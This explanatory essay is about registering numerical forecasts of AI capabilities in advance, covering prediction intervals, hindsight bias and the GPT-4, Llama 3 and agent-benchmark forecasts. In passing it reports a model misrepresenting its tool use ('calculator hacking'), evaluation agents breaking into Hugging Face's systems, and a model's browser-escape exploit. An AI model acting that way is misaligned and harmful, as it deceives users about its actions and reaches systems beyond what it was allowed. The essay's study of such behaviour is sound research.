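# Capability predictions registered in advance as a test of whether an AI model's abilities were a surprise

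## Why surprise has to be judged against an earlier prediction

A registered capability prediction is a numerical forecast of what an AI model will be able to do, which its developer puts on record before anyone can know the result. Without such a record, nobody can test a claim that a new model is more capable than expected. With one, a capability counts as a surprise if the measured result falls outside the prediction, under a rule that the forecaster fixed beforehand. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early attempt, for the language model GPT-4, and a plan to register more predictions before later large models go into training.

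### How a model comes to have a score

Pretraining is the first stage of training a large language model. It adjusts the model's internal numbers to make it better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic this takes. Developers know it roughly in advance because they decide how much hardware to run and for how long.

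Loss measures how well a model predicts the next token in a text. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the tokens of the text. Using natural logarithms, a model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a model that was always certain and right would have a loss of zero. Loss tends to fall smoothly as compute grows, which makes it convenient to forecast, but a forecaster cannot tell from a loss of 0.69 whether the model can write a working program.

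Testers measure an AI model's abilities with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method. In the HumanEval benchmark, a model writes short Python functions, which are then run against tests. OpenAI reported a score of 67.0% for GPT-4 and 48.1% for its predecessor, GPT-3.5. The pass rate on a coding problem is the probability that one attempt passes the tests.

After pretraining, the developer trains the model further, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. Testers then choose prompts, tools, any extra fine-tuning and a computing budget to draw out what the model can do, a process known as elicitation. The same model can score quite differently under different elicitation, so a score always reflects both the model and its test set-up. Release, when outsiders get access, usually comes after much of this testing. A developer can register a prediction at any point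 before the test, but predicting a score the week before release is much easier than predicting it before pretraining.

### Three kinds of number

A point prediction is a single figure, such as 60%. Nearly every result will differ from it at least slightly, so it is not enough on its own to distinguish a surprise from ordinary error. A prediction interval is a range that should contain the future result with a stated probability, such as 90%.

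People easily confuse a prediction interval with a confidence interval for a fitted curve. Suppose a forecaster fits a curve to the scores of several small models and extends it to a larger one. The confidence interval expresses uncertainty about the average score at that amount of compute. The prediction interval also accounts for how far the score of the one model the developer trains may deviate from the curve, as the small models' scores did. If the curve's estimated height has variance *v*, and single models scatter around it with variance *σ*², the width of the confidence interval is proportional to √*v* and the width of the prediction interval to √(*v* + *σ*²). Training more small models reduces *v* but does not change *σ*². Both formulas hold only if the curve keeps its shape beyond the data, which may be the shakiest assumption.

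A confidence interval for the average forecast can be much narrower than the spread of individual forecasts. DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt (2020), in *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, asked 73 people to predict how much a programme of home visits in Mozambique would raise HIV testing. The average forecast was 0.23 standard deviations, with a confidence interval of 0.19 to 0.27, but individual forecasts had a standard deviation of 0.18. If they followed a bell curve, an interval meant to contain one more person's forecast 95% of the time would run from about −0.13 to 0.59, nine times as wide as the confidence interval. A developer who published the narrow interval and treated it as the wide one would count almost every result as a surprise.

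### A standard in four parts

Before a result can count as a surprise, the forecaster needs to have supplied:

1. a named measure: which benchmark, which version, which score, and under what test set-up;
2. an interval, or a whole probability distribution, at a stated level;
3. a record, with proof of its date and wording, from before the result could be known;
4. a resolution rule, which lays down how the developer will measure the result and compare it with the prediction.

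No published standard seems to combine an interval, a resolution rule and an early record of the prediction. The interval comes from ordinary statistics, and the resolution rule comes from forecasting competitions and prediction markets, which need a way to decide who won. Social scientists have argued for recording predictions early, for reasons that also apply to AI.

Suppose that in March a developer registers a 90% prediction interval of 55 to 65% for its next model's score on a particular coding test, with one attempt per problem and a named harness (the software around the model during the test, which sets its tools and memory). In August the model scores 72%. This is an upward capability surprise, seven percentage points above the top of the interval. Because the prediction was registered, the developer cannot now claim that it expected about 70%.

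A score of 72% against a predicted 90% interval of 55 to 65% does not prove the forecasting method broken, because a forecaster with perfectly calibrated 90% intervals will still miss one time in ten. The interval also does not determine how improbable the score was. On a bell curve centred on 60%, with 90% of its area between 55 and 65%, a score of 72% or more has a chance of about 1 in 25,000. With the same centre and 90% interval but much fatter tails (Student's *t* with two degrees of freedom), the chance is near 1 in 100. A developer who wants the prediction to reflect this difference has to register the whole distribution.

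The miss also doesn't show why the model scored higher than predicted. Pretraining may have worked unusually well, later training may have raised the score, or test questions may have leaked into the training data. If the testers gave the model tools that the registered set-up excluded, the 72% can't be used to judge the prediction at all. The result was also a surprise relative to one forecaster's prediction, and an outsider who had registered 68 to 76% would have been right.

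### What people remember expecting

Without the March record, someone who already knew about the 72% would have to work out in August what the developer had expected. People do this badly. The classic evidence is a set of experiments from 1975, which a medical journal republished as Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003).

In the first experiment, students in Israel read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and gave probabilities to four possible outcomes. One group read only the description. Four other groups also read a sentence presenting one of the outcomes as the true one, with a different outcome for each group, so the sentence was false for three of them. Fischhoff ran the design six times, using four events, with four comparisons each time. In all 24 comparisons, students who had read that an outcome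 happened gave it a higher probability than students who had read no ending. The average difference was 10.8 percentage points. For a British victory, the figures were 33.8% without the ending and 57.2% with it. Unlikely outcomes gained the most, measured in odds, which makes surprises harder to recognise afterwards.

The students also weighed the evidence differently depending on which outcome they had read. One sentence in the passage was about British officers learning caution only after sharp reverses. Students who read of a British victory rated that sentence's importance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who read of a Gurkha victory rated it at 4.11. An engineer who has seen the 72% could easily do the same, remembering the one small training run that pointed to it.

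Telling people to ignore the outcome hardly helped. In the second experiment, 80 students were asked to answer as if they did not know the outcome, but their ratings of the reported outcome were still 9.2 points higher on average. In the third, 94 students guessed how other students who did not know the outcome would answer. Some of the 94 knew the outcome themselves and some did not, and knowing it added 8.7 points.

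Another study that Fischhoff describes, which he ran with Ruth Beyth, is closest to the developer's position. Shortly before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, people gave probabilities for events such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they tried to recall those probabilities. They remembered higher probabilities than they had given for events they believed had happened, and lower ones for events they believed had not. Too many of the events they had originally rated unlikely happened, but almost none of the events they remembered rating unlikely did.

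Fischhoff allowed that some of the shift in the first experiment could be legitimate learning, since an outcome gives information about the situation that led to it. But such learning does not justify a false memory of one's own forecast. He worried that people who forget how often they were surprised put their beliefs to "inordinately weak tests" and find little reason to change them.

The strength of the bias is less certain. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. They also repeated a study from Slovic and Fischhoff (1977), *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, with 608 people and found an average effect of 0.40. This study is closer to AI testing because its participants judged the results of scientific experiments. But Seda and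 colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, ran a preregistered repeat of the second experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference; pooling all the comparisons gave an effect of only 0.12. An online atlas of replications lists another failed attempt to repeat Fischhoff's 1975 experiments, from 2024. Both failures come from projects on hindsight and depressive symptoms, so they may not be independent of each other.

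So hindsight bias probably exists, and its size varies a good deal with the people and the material. A written record is useful even if the bias is small, because a company has commercial reasons to remember having been in control and outsiders cannot audit what it remembers.

### Forecasts of research results

Social scientists have faced this problem with their own findings. Behavioral Scientist's *Solving the Problem of “Obviousness” with Prediction Platforms* describes how the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld reviewed a large study of American soldiers in 1949. He listed supposed findings that sounded too obvious to need research, such as that southerners coped better than northerners with the heat of the South Sea islands, and then told readers that the researchers had not found any of them.

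DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt (2019), in *Predict science to improve science*, proposed collecting forecasts of a study's results before the results are known. Researchers normally compare a result with the hypothesis of no effect, so a study that finds no effect seems uninteresting and often goes unpublished. If experts had forecast a large effect, the recorded forecasts would show that the result was a surprise. The economists also hoped that track records would show whose forecasts deserve more weight when a team chooses which experiments to run.

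Their platform sends 5- to 15-minute surveys to forecasters, who don't see each other's answers. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed the platform's first 100 projects, which drew 53,298 forecasts; 66 of the projects had results. Forecasters overestimated the effects on average, but the average forecast was a fairly good guide to the real effect. More confident forecasters were less accurate, which is a reason for caution when a developer offers a very narrow interval.

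In an earlier pilot, DellaVigna and colleagues had some people forecast on a slider that ran from −0.5 to 0.5 standard deviations, and others on one that ran from −1.0 to 1.0. The average forecast was 0.12 with the shorter slider and 0.21 with the longer one. The record of a prediction should therefore include the form of the question as well as the answer.

The parallel with AI is limited because most of the platform's forecasters have no stake in the study, while a developer that predicts its own model's score also trains the model and often runs the test.

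### Danger, harm and sudden jumps

It is easy to confuse a surprising capability with one that crosses a danger threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rules for dangerous capabilities, ties safeguards to levels named High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and build working exploits for them without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal.

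On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical designation, the first at that level. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known vulnerabilities. In expert-led trials, it had also built an attack that broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer running it.

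Neither announcement gives an earlier numerical forecast of Astra's scores. They compare Astra with previous models, which shows progress but not whether anyone at OpenAI was surprised. The perfect score on ExploitBench would have been expected if the company had registered an interval of 90 to 100%, but a large surprise if it had registered 50 to 70%. The designation and the safeguards would be the same in both cases. A company can also prepare for a model to cross a threshold without making a numerical forecast, as OpenAI says it did in June 2025, when its models were nearing the High level in biology. And a surprising score, such as the invented 72% on a coding test, may be far from any danger threshold.

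A developer can forecast an ability perfectly and still fail to contain it, because whether the ability does damage depends heavily on who has access and what safeguards hold. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says Astra took no part, and no earlier model had the Critical designation, so the intrusion came from models below the top threshold. Astra's designation is based on test results.

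Finally, an abrupt rise in scores is a surprise only if it differs from what was predicted. On a task named Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model can judge if a bet was worth taking regardless of how it turned out, earlier models had done worse as they grew larger. GPT-4 reversed the trend, and OpenAI gave this as an example of a capability that remains hard to predict. Anyone who extended the trend from the smaller models would have predicted a further decline. But other researchers had already reported similar reversals, and a forecaster who took them seriously could have registered an upturn, in which case the sudden rise would not have been a surprise. A steady rise can also be a surprise. Scores of 36%, 54% and 72% from three successive models lie on a straight line, but if the developer had expected progress to slow and registered 55 to 65% for the third model, its score of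 72% would be a surprise.

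## What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

While GPT-4 was in training, OpenAI forecast its loss on OpenAI's own source code and its pass rates on groups of HumanEval problems. For each forecast, OpenAI fitted a curve to the results of much smaller models and extended it to GPT-4's compute. The purpose was mainly practical. A company can't train a model of that size several times to find good settings, so engineers tune small models and need to know that the same methods will work at full scale. If the large model's results match the curve, training has probably gone as intended.

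### Loss on an internal codebase

The formula for the loss forecast was

*L*(*C*) = *aC*ᵇ + *c*

where *C* is training compute and *L* is the model's final loss. The exponent *b* is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows. The constant *c* is the irreducible loss, which remains however much compute the developer spends, because even a perfect predictor can't know exactly what a programmer will type next. OpenAI measured compute in units of GPT-4's own, so GPT-4 sits at *C* = 1 and its predicted loss is simply *a* + *c*.

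The constant *c* matters a lot over such a long extrapolation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the true curve is 0.3*C*^(−0.1) + 1.0. A model with a millionth of GPT-4's compute then has a loss of 2.19, and a model with a ten-thousandth has 1.75. A forecaster who fitted a pure power law to those two points, without *c*, would predict 1.12 for GPT-4, but the true curve gives 1.30. The forecaster has to estimate *c* from small models whose losses are still well above it.

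OpenAI fitted its curve to models trained with the same methods as GPT-4 and at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. It made the prediction shortly after the GPT-4 run began, and says it used no partial results from the run. The training data did not include the codebase, so GPT-4 could not have memorised it.

According to OpenAI, the curve predicted the final loss "with high accuracy". The technical report shows this on a chart but gives neither the predicted loss nor the measured one. The chart's vertical axis runs from 1 to 6 bits per word, so an error of 0.05 would be hard to see. Differences of roughly that size can matter. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, reports losses on an internal codebase of 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, a gap of only about 0.08, though these figures may not be in bits per word.

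### Pass rates on HumanEval

The other forecast was closer to an ability that people care about. For a set *P* of coding problems, OpenAI took the logarithm of the model's pass rate on each problem, averaged the logarithms and reversed the sign. The result falls towards zero as the pass rates approach 100%. It roughly followed a power law:

−E_P[log(pass rate)] = *αC*⁻ᵏ

E_P is the average over the problems in *P*, and *α* and *k* are positive constants. Averaging was necessary because performance on a single problem sometimes got worse as models grew.

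The logarithm of a pass rate is undefined when the rate is zero. If a small model solves a problem on average once in 10,000 attempts, testers who make 1,000 attempts have about a 90% chance of seeing no successes. OpenAI therefore kept only problems that every model in the comparison had solved at least once in a large number of attempts. The technical report does not give the number of attempts.

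Because of this restriction, the forecast covered only problems that models with a thousandth of GPT-4's compute or less could already solve occasionally. It predicted how much more reliably GPT-4 would solve them. It could not predict a first success on a problem that all the smaller models always failed, which is probably what most people mean by a surprising capability. OpenAI hypothesised that the same relationship holds for all HumanEval problems, but it could not fit the curve to problems the smaller models never solved.

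HumanEval has 164 problems, according to EA Crux Project's *AI Capabilities Metrics*. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest and sorted the other 149 into six difficulty buckets based on how the smaller models had done. It then made a prediction for each bucket.

The technical report charts only the third-easiest bucket, where OpenAI calls the predictions "very accurate". OpenAI briefly reports that its predictions for the other five buckets did almost as well. The main exception was the easiest bucket, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. OpenAI doesn't say how much worse, or whether it chose to display the third-easiest bucket before seeing the results.

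One miss in six predictions would not discredit the method. Even if OpenAI had registered six independent, perfectly calibrated 90% intervals, the chance of at least one miss would have been 47%. But OpenAI published no intervals, so nobody can tell whether the miss on the easiest bucket was a downward capability surprise or an ordinary prediction error.

OpenAI does not explain the miss. It may have occurred because the pass-rate formula has no term like the irreducible loss *c*, so it predicts that errors will vanish as compute grows. If a few problems have ambiguous instructions or faulty tests, some errors will remain, and they would show up first where the model makes almost no other errors. The logarithm also magnifies small gaps between pass rates near 100%. If the forecast for a single problem is 97% and the actual pass rate is 94%, the measure doubles from 0.03 to 0.06.

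### A worked forecast, with an interval

An example with invented values shows how such a forecast works. Suppose the measure (minus the average log pass rate) is 2.0 for a model trained with 10⁻⁵ of GPT-4's compute (*C* = 10⁻⁵) and 1.0 for a model at *C* = 10⁻³. The measure halves when compute grows a hundredfold, so the exponent *k* is log 2 / log 100, or about 0.15. GPT-4 used a thousand times the compute of the larger model, so the forecast for GPT-4 is 1.0 × 1000^(−0.15), or about 0.35.

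Converting this back into a pass rate gives e^(−0.35), or about 70%. This is a geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of the pass rates on *n* problems.

The forecast depends heavily on *k*. If the curve still passes through 1.0 at *C* = 10⁻³ but *k* is 0.12, the measure for GPT-4 is 0.44 and the geometric-mean pass rate is about 65%. If *k* is 0.18, the pass rate is about 75%. A forecaster who was 90% sure that *k* lay between 0.12 and 0.18, and certain of everything else, could register a 90% interval of 65 to 75%.

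In practice the forecaster isn't certain of everything else. Suppose there are five small models, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³, and their measures scatter around the fitted curve by about 5%. On logarithmic axes the curve is a straight line, and the ordinary formula for the variance of a new observation applies:

*σ*²(1 + 1/*n* + *d*²/*S*)

Here *σ* is the scatter, *n* is the number of small models, *d* is the distance from the middle of the small models to GPT-4, and *S* is the sum of the small models' squared distances from that middle. Counting distance in powers of ten, *d* is 4 and *S* is 2.5, so the bracket is 1 + 0.2 + 6.4. Most of the uncertainty comes from the length of the extrapolation. With these numbers, the 90% range for *k* is about 0.12 to 0.18. The 90% prediction interval for GPT-4's pass rate is wider, roughly 62 to 77%, so a measured pass rate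 of 80% would be a surprise but 75% would not.

The forecaster could narrow the interval by including smaller models. With the same scatter and the same *k*, five models spread from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³ would give an interval of about 65 to 75%. But very small models fail more problems, so requiring every model to have solved every problem would leave fewer and easier problems to forecast. Neither interval accounts for the chance that the power law fails between 10⁻³ and 1.

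### Why the 67.0% score was not the forecast

It is tempting to read GPT-4's headline HumanEval score of 67.0% as the number that OpenAI predicted, but the forecast was about something else.

The headline score is an ordinary average over the whole benchmark, while the forecasts were of geometric means within buckets. These can differ greatly. If a model has a 70% pass rate on each of ten problems, both averages are 70%. If it always solves nine of them and solves the tenth 2.8% of the time, the geometric mean is still 70% but the ordinary average is 90%. So even a perfect forecast of the geometric mean does not determine the headline score.

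The headline score also includes the 15 problems excluded from the forecast. They make up 9% of HumanEval, so GPT-4's results on them could move the score by up to nine percentage points. To predict the headline score, a developer would need to forecast the ordinary average for each bucket and the results on the hardest problems, for which the method has no data.

HumanEval would be a poor test of surprise for current models. EA Crux Project lists a score of 96.3% for OpenAI's later model o3, which leaves almost no room for a model to score higher than predicted.

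### A trend that reversed

The technical report also includes a capability that OpenAI did not forecast. GPT-4 reversed the decline in performance seen in earlier models on Hindsight Neglect, a betting task from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse.

OpenAI had registered no numerical prediction for this task, so the reversal did not contradict one. But neither formula could produce a decline followed by a recovery, because with *b* negative and *k* positive, both curves move in only one direction as compute grows. The same limitation applies within HumanEval, where performance on some individual problems got worse with scale, but averaging over a bucket hides this.

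### How the forecasts compare with the standard

The GPT-4 forecasts come closer to meeting the standard's requirement for a named measure than to meeting its other three. But an outsider can't repeat either test. Although HumanEval is public, the technical report doesn't list which problems were in which bucket or how many attempts each model had, and the codebase used in the other test is private.

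OpenAI published no interval for either forecast. It also set no rule for deciding whether a prediction had succeeded, so "very accurate" is OpenAI's own judgement, made after it saw the result.

OpenAI says that it "registered" the HumanEval predictions before training finished, using only information from before training began. This record is the hardest part to assess, because the technical report doesn't say where or on what date OpenAI registered the predictions, and it presents them together with the results. OpenAI may well have followed the procedure exactly, but someone making a forecast during training could have seen early results from the model, and readers have only the company's word that nobody used them. A public, dated forecast was possible at the time. At least one outsider posted predictions about GPT-4 before its release, and *Retrospective on GPT-4 predictions after the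 release of GPT-4* compares them with what OpenAI announced.

The GPT-4 Technical Report claims success in predicting "some aspects" of GPT-4's performance, but it doesn't list every forecast OpenAI made, so readers can't tell how many others there were. To its credit, OpenAI disclosed the miss on the easiest bucket and published Hindsight Neglect, though neither helped its case. The forecasts are decent evidence that loss and some pass rates can be extrapolated across a factor of 1,000 or more in compute, but much weaker evidence about whether GPT-4's abilities surprised its developers.

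### What became of the plan

For later models, OpenAI planned to "register performance predictions across various capabilities before large model training begins", and it hoped this would become a common goal in the field. This would have been stricter than its approach to GPT-4, for which it forecast the loss after training had begun, and would have covered more than a single coding benchmark.

A web search for the plan's wording finds no later OpenAI registration of capability scores. This is weak evidence that none exists, since the system cards for GPT-4.5 or GPT-5 (the safety documents that accompany a release) might word a forecast differently, and OpenAI may keep registrations private. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) evaluates Astra largely by comparison with earlier models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. Its section on forecasting is about misaligned behaviour (model actions that go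 against what the developer or user intended) in OpenAI employees' coding work.

Changes in how OpenAI builds models may be part of the reason. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on post-training, the stage after pretraining, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*. A forecast based on total training compute would have ranked GPT-5 below GPT-4.5, but GPT-5 outperformed it. Forecasting a model like GPT-5 would require predicting how much post-training adds, which the GPT-4 method does not account for.

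In November 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra was its first externally released model to reach the High level for AI self-improvement. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi called this "also to be expected" in terms of underlying capabilities. He may be right, but OpenAI registered no forecast to check that against.

OpenAI's closest published follow-up concerns misbehaviour. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues predicted how often GPT-5.4 Thinking, a model from March 2026, would misbehave in 20 specified ways, such as deceiving users about its tools. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model labelled the replies, and the share with a given fault became the predicted rate for real use after release.

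OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that predictions for several GPT-5-series models were off by a median factor of 1.5. Only the GPT-5.4 predictions were registered in advance; the rest were retrospective. The largest GPT-5.4 error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but presents this as a web search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

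This study comes much closer to the standard than the GPT-4 forecasts did. The team filed its predictions with the Open Science Framework, a public registry, and fixed the categories, the measurement period and the scoring method. However, it registered single numbers without intervals. The team first filed on 6 March, before the model's release, and filed revised predictions on 20 April after improving its simulation. By then the measurement period was over and the data existed, although the team says none of its members looked at the outcomes until the next day.

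The revision affected the result for one registered hypothesis, that the simulation would be more accurate than estimates from OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. With the March predictions, an advantage at least as large as the observed one would have turned up by chance about 13% of the time; with the April predictions, 0.6% of the time. After seeing the outcomes, the team found and corrected errors in its inputs, and the figure became 4.7%. The corrected results did not support another hypothesis, that the simulation would be more accurate than assuming each fault stays as common as it was in the previous model.

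Williams and colleagues also registered a prediction that no unlisted kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies. A fault occurring at that rate should appear about 20 times in their sample of roughly 700,000 replies, and the chance of seeing it fewer than ten times is about 0.5%. They audited the sample and found no new kind. The test depends on the team's assumption that the audit would catch every fault that occurred at least ten times. A developer could similarly register a prediction that open-ended testing will find no capability outside a published list, but it would first need to define what counts as a new capability.

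## How far capability scores can be predicted

OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4 did not extend to ordinary benchmark scores. To predict such a score, a forecaster has to estimate loss from training compute, then performance on a particular task from loss, and then what the finished model will do after post-training and under a given test set-up. Each step adds error, and the later steps usually add more.

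### From compute to loss to score

The step from compute to loss uses a scaling law, like the curve OpenAI fitted for GPT-4. To get from loss to a score, forecasters often fit an S-shaped curve, because a score can't go below zero or above 100%:

score = 1 / (1 + e^((*L* − *m*)/*s*))

Here *L* is the loss, *m* is the loss at which the score is 50%, and *s* sets how gradually the score rises as the loss falls.

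Suppose, with invented numbers, that *m* is 0.80 and *s* is 0.02. A forecaster who predicts a loss of 0.80 therefore predicts a score of 50%. If the model's loss is actually 0.79, its score is 62%. Near the top of the curve, where the predicted score is 95%, the same error in the loss changes the score by only about two points.

The curve relating loss to score won't fit perfectly either. If the loss forecast has a standard error of 0.01 and scores scatter around the curve by 5 points, the combined error is about 13 points in the middle of the range. A 90% prediction interval would then extend roughly 22 points above and below the predicted score, even though the loss forecast was accurate to about 1%.

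Meta followed this chain for Llama 3, a family of models that anyone can download, and described the forecast in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta's researchers wanted to predict accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions from school exams. They used the loss on the right answers to these questions rather than the loss on general text, which removed one source of error.

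"The Llama 3 Herd of Models" forecast its largest model's accuracy on the ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, in two steps. The first step used small models, trained with between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² arithmetic operations, to relate compute to loss, which is lower when a model assigns the correct answer a higher probability. The second step fitted an S-shaped curve from loss to accuracy, using the small models and the older Llama 2 models, which had been trained with more compute. The largest Llama 3 model was trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, 3,800 times as many as the largest small model, and did slightly better than forecast.

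The extrapolation is impressive, but Meta showed it for only one benchmark and gave no prediction interval. The largest model also scored well above 90%, where the curve is nearly flat and even a poor loss forecast would barely change the predicted score. A benchmark where the model scored near 50% would have been a harder test of the method.

### Probability on the wrong answers

A model can get better at predicting the right answer to a multiple-choice question and still start choosing a wrong one. Suppose a small model assigns a probability of 0.02 to the right answer and 0.01 to the most likely wrong answer, with the rest going to text that isn't among the choices. Testers compare only the listed choices, so they count the question as correct. A larger model assigns 0.20 to the right answer and 0.30 to the same wrong one. Its loss on the right answer is 1.6, compared with 3.9 for the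 small model, but it gets the question wrong.

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues identified this as a major reason multiple-choice scores are hard to predict. They tested five families of openly available models on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they measured how closely the models' results tracked their training compute at each stage of the calculation that turns probabilities into a score.

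On ARC Challenge, the benchmark Meta had used, the logarithm of the right answer's probability tracked compute closely, with a correlation above 0.75 on about 90% of questions. That share fell to about 40% when the researchers divided the right answer's probability by the total probability of all the listed choices. Converting the result to right or wrong weakened the relationship further. The measures ranked in the same order in at least 82% of the comparisons across benchmarks, model families and statistics.

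Scores become harder to predict as soon as the calculation includes the wrong choices, even before answers are marked right or wrong. This affects a popular remedy, replacing accuracy with a smoother measure. Schaeffer and colleagues tried the Brier score, which here adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the choices. It gives partial credit, but it also depends on the wrong choices and did not restore the lost predictability.

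Such effects need not cancel out over thousands of questions, because accuracy depends on whether any single wrong answer is more probable than the right one. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 is correct if it splits the remaining 0.6 equally among three wrong answers, but incorrect if it puts all 0.6 on one of them. The average probability of the wrong answers is 0.2 in both cases, so it does not distinguish them.

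A forecaster could try to fit a separate curve for every wrong answer to every question. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities a model assigns to right and wrong choices tend to rise together as compute grows, which gives this approach some support. But for any given probability on the right answer, the probability on the wrong ones could vary by several orders of magnitude.

The largest models studied had only 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the sizes of these effects may differ in current models. Coding and agent tasks have no fixed list of wrong answers, so forecasters need other evidence about how well small models' scores predict those of large models on these tasks.

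In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho pooled existing data on how task performance changes with scale and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. In the others, performance could jump, fluctuate or get worse. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment, such as using different text to measure the loss, could also change the trend. The 39% figure depends on which tasks and models were in the data, so it isn't a success rate for capability forecasts in general. But forecasters can't assume that performance will scale smoothly on one benchmark because it did on another.

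### Gains from reinforcement learning

None of these curves covers reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and training makes its successful behaviour more likely. Developers now rely on it heavily to improve reasoning and coding.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues studied how predictable the gains from reinforcement learning are in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), using more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They fitted S-shaped curves to a model's pass rate during training, each with a ceiling that the pass rate approaches but does not exceed. In their longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results of the next 50,000.

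This forecast was much easier than Meta's. It covered a doubling of compute rather than a factor of 3,800, and it needed results from the first half of the run. The main test problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so a good forecast on them doesn't show how the model will do on unfamiliar work. The ceiling also differed between training recipes. A developer could use the method to register a prediction partway through training, but before training it would have to guess the ceiling from other runs.

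### Forecasting agents from release dates

An outsider usually doesn't know a company's compute, let alone its reinforcement-learning recipe. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to use public information to predict the capabilities of the best agents available at a given time. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line.

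Of the six methods compared, two predicted a benchmark score directly from compute or release date, using an S-shaped curve. The other four first predicted a general measure of ability with a straight line, then converted it to a score.

One of these general measures was an Elo rating, a method borrowed from chess. It is calculated from users' choices on the website Chatbot Arena, where they pick the better of two models' answers. The other was PC-1, a weighted combination of benchmark scores chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. An earlier study had found that such a combination explained about 80% of the variation.

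To test the methods, the researchers sorted 38 models into four groups by release date. They predicted the scores of each group after the first by fitting each method to all the earlier groups. This is a backtest, which uses only earlier data to forecast results that already exist. The table gives the typical error (root mean square), in percentage points, for models that had the best score at their release date or compute level.

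| Method | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Directly to the score | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through an Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date was a better predictor than compute in both two-step methods. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that it reflects improvements in training methods as well as growing compute. But it is an odd basis for a developer's prediction, because holding a finished model from March until September would raise the forecast without changing the model.

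The differences between the better methods may also be noise, because there were few leading models to predict. For the real forecasts, the researchers chose to predict Elo from release date and then scores from Elo, since almost all leading models had Elo ratings.

They forecast scores on three benchmarks for January 2026. SWE-bench Verified tests whether agents can fix real software problems. Cybench contains cybersecurity challenges. RE-Bench tests machine-learning research engineering, and a score of 1 matches a baseline set by human experts.

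For the first two benchmarks, the researchers made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation. Low elicitation meant their own simple harness, with two command shells, a file editor and a limit of 50 messages. High elicitation meant the best publicly known harnesses. The choice of harness already made a large difference, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple harness and 62.2% with the best public one.

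The forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were 54% with low elicitation and 87% with high elicitation, although the paper's list of contributions gives 55% and 85%. The corresponding forecasts for Cybench were 55% and 66%. The forecast for RE-Bench was 0.73.

By January 2026, the best result on SWE-bench Verified was lower than forecast. Anthropic had reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, about the highest published score at the time. But the low-elicitation forecast was much too low. The same model scored about 74% on the benchmark's own leaderboard for a minimal agent that could use only a command line.

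The comparison is imperfect because the minimal agent was not the harness that Pimpale and colleagues had used. Still, they had predicted a 33-point gap between simple and elaborate harnesses, and the actual gap was probably closer to seven points. Through post-training, models had learned to do much of what designers once had to build into the harness. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that they fitted their curves mostly to models from before this change and that progress might be faster as a result.

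The best score may have fallen short of the forecast partly because the forecasters assumed a perfect agent would score 100%. If a benchmark has tests that reject correct solutions, as SWE-bench Verified does, scores will level off sooner.

In autumn 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 76.5% of the Cybench challenges it tried, given ten attempts at each. The high-elicitation forecast of 66% didn't specify a number of attempts, so it is unclear whether this result counts against the forecast.

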